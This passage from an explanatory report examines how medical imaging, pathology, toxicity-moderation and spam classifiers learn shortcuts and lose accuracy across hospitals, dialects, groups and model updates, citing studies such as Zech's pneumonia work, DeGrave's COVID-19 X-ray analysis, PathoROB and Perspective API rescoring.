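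That figure follows from how AUROC compares random pairs of one positive and one negative case. If prevalence in the test images matches the full collections, about 92% of the positives come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negatives from the NIH. About 73% of pairs therefore have a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and get the same score, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. Adding 0.73 and 0.13 gives an AUROC of 0.86.

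A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. It relied heavily on the small metal tokens that technicians use to mark the left or right side of the body. Covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

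### How a hospital marker becomes a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights so that its predictions match the labels more closely. The network can learn to rely on any feature that improves the match, even one unrelated to the disease.

In the pooled images, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH are labelled as pneumonia, so the odds of a pneumonia label are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai (0.52 compared with 0.012). A network that recognises the hospital's marker on an image can use this difference without using the lungs. If the lungs give no evidence either way, the best prediction is the pneumonia rate at the hospital shown by the marker. That prediction is right for these two hospitals, so using the marker improves the network's score on held-back images from them.

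At a third hospital, the marker may be unrelated to pneumonia. Suppose that only 1% of its patients have pneumonia, but its scanners leave the same traces as Mount Sinai's. A patient whose lungs give no evidence either way would get a score of 34%. If every image has these traces, all the scores rise. The ranking of patients may stay the same, but a threshold copied from Mount Sinai would produce many false alarms. If only some of the hospital's scanners leave the traces, the ranking also gets worse, because healthy patients from those scanners can score higher than patients with pneumonia from the others.

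Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
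| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the network's internal AUROC rose and its AUROC at Indiana fell. A developer who chose among these five networks by internal AUROC would have picked the one with the lowest AUROC at Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals, but all four unbalanced sets show the same pattern.

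A classifier trained and used within one hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier could also use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

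Some shortcuts work at every hospital and still put patients at risk. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on later X-rays. A classifier trained on these images may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well in external validation, because other hospitals also use chest tubes, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

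The study simulated screening and did not follow patients, but it gives an idea of the burden on a new hospital. The researchers set each threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in the test set. At Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals then flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of its flags were correct. That percentage is so low largely because few of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. A real hospital would also have to choose its threshold without already having the correct diagnosis for every image.

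Differences in labelling also limit this comparison, as they did for sepsis. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Most Mount Sinai images also came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may reflect these differences in labels and patients as well as shortcuts.

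### COVID-19 X-rays and the search for shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second combined 1,596 positive images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative images from a single hospital in the same region.

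Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. They checked this because a patient can test positive for the virus without showing any sign of it on an X-ray, so the labels might not all have meant the same thing.

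To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left/right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second type of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

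Neither method proves that a marker changes the classifier's output, so the researchers edited images directly. They swapped only the markers between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

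DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. In announcing the journal version, the university's Allen School (2021) went further and described the models as ignoring clinically significant indicators. The saliency maps do not support so strong a claim, because some highlighted the lungs. It is hard to measure how much of the performance was genuine, because some shortcuts also work on external data. For example, in both datasets, the angle of the X-ray was easy to detect and the patient's position differed between positive and negative images. A network that uses these features can pass external validation without learning much about the disease.

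Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the Valencia project that had supplied DeGrave's positive images, which suggests that much of the problem came from pairing positives and negatives from different collections. The tests covered only some kinds of shortcut, so the curated datasets may contain others.

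Both X-ray studies used DenseNet-121, an image network from the late 2010s. They explain how shortcuts arise but do not give error rates for the X-ray software that hospitals buy today. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or particular network designs, and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

### Tumour detection in Camelyon17-WILDS

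Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining thin, stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset contains 455,954 small patches taken from scans of these slices at five hospitals. Developers train a classifier to predict whether each patch contains tumour tissue, using patches from some of the hospitals, and then test it on patches from a hospital that was not in the training data.

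The dataset is part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets for studying distribution shifts that arise in real use. The others include satellite images, wildlife photographs and the online comments of CivilComments-WILDS. On all ten, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse on OOD data than on ID data, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap.

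Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops for their benchmark, so these results do not show how common such failures are. They left out several datasets where the shift caused no appreciable drop, including product reviews from different product categories and street scenes from different places. A large drop on Camelyon17-WILDS therefore shows that a change of hospital can cause serious errors in tumour detection, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely such errors are with its own slides.

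The size of a drop also depends on the comparison. The obvious method is to subtract a model's accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy at the hospitals it was trained on. But the new hospital may simply have harder cases, such as smaller tumours or blurrier slides, on which even a locally trained model would do poorly. To isolate the effect of the shift, the model should be compared with one trained on data from the test hospital, using the same test images for both:

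loss due to shift = performance of a locally trained model − performance of the transferred model

In Zech's pneumonia results, comparing each network's AUROC at the new site with its AUROC at home gives the wrong answer about which move reduced performance more. The Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell by 0.085, from 0.802 at home to 0.717 on NIH images, while the NIH network's fell by only 0.055, from 0.750 at home to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. But networks trained locally reached 0.750 on NIH images and 0.802 at Mount Sinai, so the loss due to shift was only 0.033 for the move to the NIH and 0.107 for the move to Mount Sinai.

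The comparison is only fair if both models have similar amounts of training data. A hospital with twenty labelled slides might train a poor local model and wrongly conclude that the shift does no harm. It can instead train one model on other hospitals' slides and a second on the same slides plus some of its own, then test both on its remaining slides. Networks trained on the same data can perform differently if they start from different random weights, so the hospital should train each model several times. A difference between hospitals that is no larger than the difference between repeated runs is weak evidence of a shift effect.

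A single test hospital may also be unusually easy or hard. In leave-one-hospital-out testing, researchers train a model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until they have tested on every hospital. The spread of results gives a better idea of how the model might perform at a new hospital. But five hospitals give only five results, however many thousands of patches each one supplies.

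Even tests on these five centres can be less informative than they appear, because some of the centres used the same scanner model. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) lists the scanners at the five Dutch centres behind the Camelyon slides. Three centres shared one model, and the other two each used a model that no other centre had. When a test leaves out one of the three, the training data still contain slides from its scanner model. Leaving out either of the other two is a harder test, and a better guide to how a classifier will perform at a hospital with a scanner that the developer has never used.

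### Hospital signals in pathology foundation models

Developers of tumour classifiers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled tissue images from many sources. The model turns each image patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings. According to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, the foundation models' training sets range from thousands to millions of slides, and the models have up to a billion parameters.

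Such varied data doesn't automatically teach a model to ignore the hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. These pathology models learn without labels, using methods that capture any differences between images, whether they come from the tissue or from the scanner and stain.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the effect in ten public models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

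robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

An index below 1 means that the centre influences similarity more than the cancer type does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. The exception was Virchow2, at 1.2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

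A model that encodes which hospital an image came from does not necessarily make errors because of it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that problems arise when technical differences correlate with clinical labels. De Jong and colleagues therefore took a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours that led to its errors. All five centres had supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so for these cancers 20% of such neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. A breast cancer patch could be labelled as colon cancer because it resembled colon patches from the same centre.

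Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 models and created PathoROB, a public benchmark of how strongly hospital differences affect pathology models. The models differed considerably, but all had shortcomings. According to a figure caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the source hospital of most patches could be identified from every model's embeddings. Models with a lower robustness index tended to generalise less well, and Kömen and colleagues warn that the resulting diagnostic errors could be serious enough to prevent safe clinical use.

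Other recent work finds that accuracy still depends on the hospital. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports that classifiers built on foundation models often perform worse when trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent clinical benchmark in which no model was consistently best and performance varied appreciably between sites.

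### Attempts to remove the hospital signal

Site-balanced sampling gives every hospital in the training data the same prevalence, so recognising the hospital no longer helps predict the label. In Zech's experiment this nearly eliminated the gap between internal and external AUROC (0.739 and 0.732). The network trained on all the available NIH and Mount Sinai images had a much larger gap (0.931 and 0.815), but its AUROC at Indiana was higher than the balanced network's. The comparison does not show that balancing is harmful, because the balanced network had many fewer training images and the confidence intervals overlap. Since a small gap does not guarantee high performance, a hospital should choose a model by its expected performance on new patients rather than by the size of the gap.

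Balancing can also waste data. To bring both full collections to a prevalence of 5%, a developer would have to discard about 90% of Mount Sinai's pneumonia images and three-quarters of all the NIH images, or give them much less weight. Balancing by hospital does not remove differences between departments, and it is impossible for datasets like DeGrave's, where one source supplied all the positives and another supplied all the negatives.

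More varied training data help, but the evidence does not suggest that they are enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between training-set size and robustness in Kömen's evaluation. Models trained on more data often differ in other ways, such as size and training method, so the correlation does not show how much the data contributed. There are also exceptions, such as Phikon-v2, which de Jong and colleagues found less robust than the original Phikon it was meant to improve on. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that the diversity of the data matters more than the volume. A million slides from one laboratory would contain very little information about how other laboratories' slides look.

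Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. It can correct for a laboratory that uses more dye, but not for differences in how thickly technicians cut the tissue or how sharply the scanner focuses. Batch correction instead adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals' typical values. A cancer centre's typical slide may differ from a general hospital's partly because its patients are sicker, so the correction may also remove some information about disease. Kömen and colleagues tried both methods together and report that corrections of this kind reduced the risk of errors, but according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, performance still dropped across medical centres.

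A newer approach is to retrain the foundation model so that it responds less to differences in scanners and stains. Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, retrained ten models this way and tested them on PathoROB. PathoROB's robustness index has a maximum of 1 and uses a different scale from de Jong's. The table shows results for six of the models on the Camelyon slides and on average across the benchmark's three datasets.

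| Model | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.907 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 | 0.886 | 0.918 |

Before retraining, Phikon-v2's embeddings of images from the five Camelyon centres fell into groups that partly matched the centre and did not match the presence of tumour at all. The three centres with the same scanner model formed a single group, which suggests that the scanner accounted for much of the difference between centres. After retraining, the groups matched the tumour labels fairly well and the centres hardly at all. None of the five centres had supplied images for the retraining, so the improvement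 carried over to unfamiliar hospitals.

Retraining also raised the models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, from 54.9 to 56.6. But a higher robustness index does not guarantee a particular sensitivity or specificity at a new hospital, because the index measures how embeddings are arranged. The results also come from a company that develops such models, and they vary with the model being retrained. The original Phikon, which is not in the table, improved from 0.011 to only 0.244 on the Camelyon slides.

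## Toxicity classifiers across groups, dialects and model updates

A toxicity classifier estimates whether readers would find a comment abusive. It may learn a shortcut, treating the name of a religious, ethnic or sexual minority as evidence of abuse because that name often appears in the abusive comments it was trained on.

### How the name of a group becomes a sign of abuse

Toxicity labels come from crowdworkers, who are paid online to judge comments against a definition of toxicity. A widely used definition, from Google's Jigsaw unit, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Several crowdworkers judge each comment, and the majority verdict usually becomes the label.

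Some groups attract more abuse than others, so raters mark a larger share of the comments that mention them as toxic. In the test data of CivilComments-WILDS, the dataset of online comments in Koh's benchmark, raters marked 32% of comments that mention Black people as toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. A classifier that raises its score whenever a comment contains the word "Black" will match these labels better when the rest of the comment is ambiguous. On a forum where Black users talk about their own lives, the same classifier produces false positives. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw's early tests found that its classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

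Training data can also be less varied than their size suggests. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of tweets in which one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on that collection may learn to recognise those two people's writing styles.

### Average accuracy and the worst group in CivilComments-WILDS

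CivilComments-WILDS contains about 450,000 comments, each reviewed by at least ten crowdworkers. Koh and colleagues split them into 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. They kept all comments on the same article together, so a classifier cannot do well just by recognising an argument from its training data. Raters also recorded whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

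For each identity, the researchers calculate the classifier's sensitivity on toxic comments and its specificity on non-toxic ones. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these 16 figures. They measure the two labels separately because two groups could have the same overall accuracy while one mostly suffers false alarms and the other missed abuse.

DistilBERT, a small language model, had an average accuracy of 92.2% when trained in the standard way, but its worst-group accuracy was only 56.0%. One of its weakest groups was toxic comments that mention other religions, of which it caught 57.4%. The errors in this group were toxic comments the model missed, although the dataset is better known for testing whether classifiers flag harmless mentions of identity.

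Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because the group is so small. The test data contain only 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, and the classifier missed about 222 of them. If it had missed all 520, its average accuracy would have fallen only from 92.2% to 92.0%.

Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. A related method, which trains the model to reduce its error on whichever class it classifies worse, gave similar results. The table shows this method's accuracy for each identity.

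| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments left alone | Toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |

This classifier wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. It also caught more of the abuse in comments that mention Black people. The classifier may raise a comment's score whenever it mentions race, which would explain both differences and fits the figures for comments about White people. When Koh and colleagues trained models specifically to do well on comments that mention Black people, results for those comments improved slightly, but accuracy fell for some other categories, including harmless comments that mention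 LGBTQ people.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap between groups. Comments that mention some groups may be harder to judge, or their labels may be less reliable. The cleanest check would be to train a separate classifier on the comments that mention each group, as a hospital might train a model on its own data, but there are too few comments for this. Those that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

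### Dialect

CivilComments-WILDS records whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. A classifier can also treat people differently because of how they write. The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues that found the dialect's surface features correlate more strongly with hate speech than those of white-aligned English.

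One likely cause is the labelling. A rater who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a friendly remark for a rude one, and a classifier trained on enough of these labels will learn to associate the dialect with abuse. A test set labelled by the same raters would not reveal the problem, because its labels would contain the same mistakes. To detect the bias, a platform needs labels from people who know the dialect.

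*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports that Jigsaw's classifier also over-flags African American English. Jigsaw has not documented who its raters were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bias comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts. The main studies cited for dialect bias date from 2019 and 2021. They are good evidence that the bias exists, but do not measure its size in 2026 moderation models.

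The same bias can affect language models, because some developers, including Google, have used Jigsaw's classifier to remove toxic text from their training data. If the filter discards a disproportionate amount of African American English, the resulting model has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and may interpret it less accurately.

### Testing one ability at a time

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of functional tests for hate speech classifiers, each covering one ability. One test uses negated hateful statements, such as a statement that a group does not deserve to suffer. Another uses slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed as friendly or proud names for themselves. Others use counter-speech that quotes a hateful statement to condemn it. A classifier that reacts to individual words will fail all of these tests, even if its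 average accuracy on ordinary comments is high.

Röttger and colleagues found that Jigsaw's classifier had fewer problems than the academic models they tested, but it still did poorly on counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three general language models, which received a definition of hate speech but no training on labelled examples. The table gives the models' error rates, averaged over several definitions.

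| Test | Correct label | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 71% | under 24% | 48% |
| Negated hateful statements | Not hateful | 37% | under 24% | 22% |
| Abuse of an individual, not a group | Not hateful | 62% | 34% | 44% |
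| Implied insults to a group | Hateful | under 6% | 42% | 29% |
| Hate with spaces added inside words | Hateful | 8% | 33% | 25% |

Llama-3 rarely missed hate speech but flagged almost all the counter-speech that quoted it. Mistral wrongly flagged fewer statements but missed much more hate speech when the spelling was altered. Llama-3 wrongly flagged only 8% of neutral statements that name a group, so these models have more trouble telling whether a writer endorses or opposes a hateful phrase than recognising that a mention of a group is harmless.

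Some errors in the table would be correct decisions on a real platform. HateCheck defines hate speech as an attack on a protected group, so it labels abuse of an individual as non-hateful, but a platform that bans all harassment would remove that abuse. The three models are older than the moderation systems of 2026, so their error rates cannot be applied to those systems.

Many platforms use a specialised moderation service instead of a general language model. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes that OpenAI's moderation tool achieved the best result on HateModerate, a 2024 benchmark that draws partly on HateCheck. A tool with the best overall score can still perform poorly on counter-speech, just as a classifier with high average accuracy can fail on one group.

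### Commercial moderation services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They used four datasets in which half the texts were hateful or toxic. The table compares two of the datasets. Civil Comments consists mostly of long comments with explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

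| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: abuse missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

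All five services missed a larger share of the abuse in SBIC. Perspective's AUROC fell from 0.97 on Civil Comments to 0.74 on SBIC. The Google team behind Perspective also created the Civil Comments dataset, so the Civil Comments result is probably closer to an in-distribution test than the SBIC result. However, the two datasets define abuse differently, so the fall does not measure distribution shift alone.

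Even with its good results on Civil Comments, many of the comments Perspective flagged in use would not be abusive. If 5% of the comments on a platform were abusive, then at the error rates in the table, Perspective would correctly flag about 395 of every 10,000 comments and wrongly flag about 314.

The threshold is another source of errors. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Perspective ranked texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. With so few false positives, its threshold could have been lower. Google's service flagged too many harmless texts. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

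To check whether group names affect the scores, the researchers swapped one group's name for another's in neutral sentences and changed nothing else, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-ray images. From this test and an analysis of how much each word contributes to the score, they concluded that the services often rely on group names to predict hate speech.

The same people can suffer both kinds of error. The services over-flagged content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed implicit hate against them. If a gay user quotes an insult to object to it, a filter may remove the reply but leave up a coded insult that prompted it. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Either kind can reduce a group's participation in public discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongly removed posts about disability led people to censor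 themselves, and they note that users may also leave a platform that does not protect them from abuse.

Errors also differ between languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a 2025 study in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and a 2021 study in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A platform that used one threshold for every language would remove too much in German and too little in Hindi. The paper also cites a 2025 evaluation on real-world data in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly, though better than academic models did.

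### When raters disagree

All these error rates are calculated as if the labels were correct, but people disagree about what is abusive. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a random panel of 11 would still label it non-toxic by majority vote about a quarter of the time. A classifier's prediction could therefore count as an error only because of which raters were chosen.

More raters would make the majority label more stable, but would not settle whose judgement should count. If most raters find a reclaimed slur offensive and most members of the group concerned do not, a larger panel from the same population will still label it offensive. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites evidence that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect their judgement in borderline cases, and recommends that a successor report how much raters disagree, and which kinds of raters disagree with each other,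 instead of averaging out the differences.

For their overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all raters agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the borderline cases, where classifiers probably make more mistakes.

### Perspective API: a classifier that changed without notice

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free online service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was processing 500 million requests a day. The *New York Times* used it to prioritize comments for human moderators and to approve those most likely to pass review. The gaming platform FACEIT used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. Coral, a commenting system, showed writers a warning before they posted, and in one controlled study 40% of users then changed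 their comment. A false positive could do more harm on FACEIT, where it could shut a player out of a game, than at the newspaper, where it might delay a reader's comment.

According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would find the comment toxic. Even if it meant a 70% probability of toxicity on such data, the Bayes correction for label shift would lower that probability to about 11% on a platform where 5% of comments are toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss abuse at the end of a long comment. The published documentation did not mention this limit.

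Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time, partly to correct its biases, and warned users that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by resubmitting, unchanged, texts that Perspective had scored before. In RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test language models, 21,744 openings scored above 0.5 in 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 did, a fall of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way.

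A platform that set its threshold at 0.5 in 2020 could therefore have removed far fewer comments later without changing anything itself. As with the sepsis alerts at Michigan, the count alone does not show whether errors increased. The new model might have stopped flagging harmless mentions of minorities, or started missing insults.

Updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text, but it did not rescore older results when Perspective changed. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored those results, yet 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed.

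Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective API and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old texts with it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with an archive of scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which provides a fixed reference for comparison.

Platforms that switch to another service will have to choose a new threshold, as with a retrained sepsis model, and they risk having the same problem with updates. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and developers call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change. Detoxify, an open-source alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and uses the same idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the platform write its own policy as a prompt,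 but changing the prompt's wording can also change the results.

### A simulated update to the model behind a classifier

Some moderation systems run a small classifier on embeddings from a language model. If the operator updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier receives embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They obtained embeddings from two Qwen language models, scaled each embedding to a length of 1, and trained a logistic regression on 70% of the comments. Its AUROC on unaltered test embeddings was 0.85 to 0.90. They then left the classifier unchanged and altered the test embeddings. In the main version, they added random noise to an embedding z and rescaled the result:

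z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the embedding, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The researchers increased σ in steps from 0 to 0.15.

Below σ = 0.01, the AUROC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Logistic regression is confident when a comment's score is far from the decision boundary, and noise can push the score far onto the wrong side. An operator who monitors average confidence might notice the dip but would have no reason to suspect that the predictions had become useless.

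The paper describes σ = 0.02 as a change of about 2% of the embedding's length, or a rotation of about 1 degree. This greatly understates the change, because the noise affects each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately. Its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which is 60% of the embedding's length and enough to rotate it by about 31 degrees. The classifier therefore collapsed after a large disturbance.

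The 2% figure does fit a second version of the experiment, in which the researchers shifted every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. But this shift adds almost the same amount to every comment's score, so the ranking and the AUROC should hardly change. Yet the paper reports that all the kinds of drift tested brought the AUROC close to chance at their largest size, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula.

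Real updates are also unlikely to look like random noise. Retraining a language model tends to move the embeddings of similar comments together, which could do less damage than independent noise of the same size, or more if it moves toxic comments towards harmless ones. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not reflect real updates and list the size of drift in production systems as unknown. They also report that it was harder to build a reliable classifier on the instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) than on the base model. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may come from size instead of tuning.

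An operator can test a real update by running the old and new language models on the same labelled comments and passing both sets of embeddings to the existing classifier. If sensitivity or specificity falls for any group, the operator can retrain the classifier before the update goes live. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update. The vendor of a service like Perspective replaces the whole system at once, so users can only resubmit a fixed set of labelled comments at regular intervals and check whether the scores have changed.

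## Spam and phishing filters tested on mail from other sources and years

Email, like patients and online comments, differs between sources and changes over the years. It also changes because spammers and fraudsters rewrite their messages when a filter blocks them.

### How a word-count filter works

Many spam filters start by counting words. The simplest encoding, called a bag of words, records how often each word in a fixed vocabulary appears in a message and ignores their order. A variant called TF-IDF gives less weight to words that appear in many messages, because such words do little to distinguish messages.

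A naive Bayes filter then compares how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail. It starts with the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training data and multiplies it by one factor for each word:

odds of spam = prior odds × product of (frequency of the word in spam ÷ frequency in legitimate mail)

Suppose "prize" makes up 0.2% of the words in spam and 0.01% of the words in legitimate mail, a ratio of 20, and "seminar" has a ratio of 1/10. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing only these two words from the filter's vocabulary has odds of 20 × 1/10 = 2 to 1, or a 67% probability, of being spam. The method is called naive because it multiplies the ratios as if words appeared independently. A support vector machine (SVM) can also give each word a weight, but it sets all the weights together to leave the widest possible gap between the spam and the legitimate messages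 in the training data.

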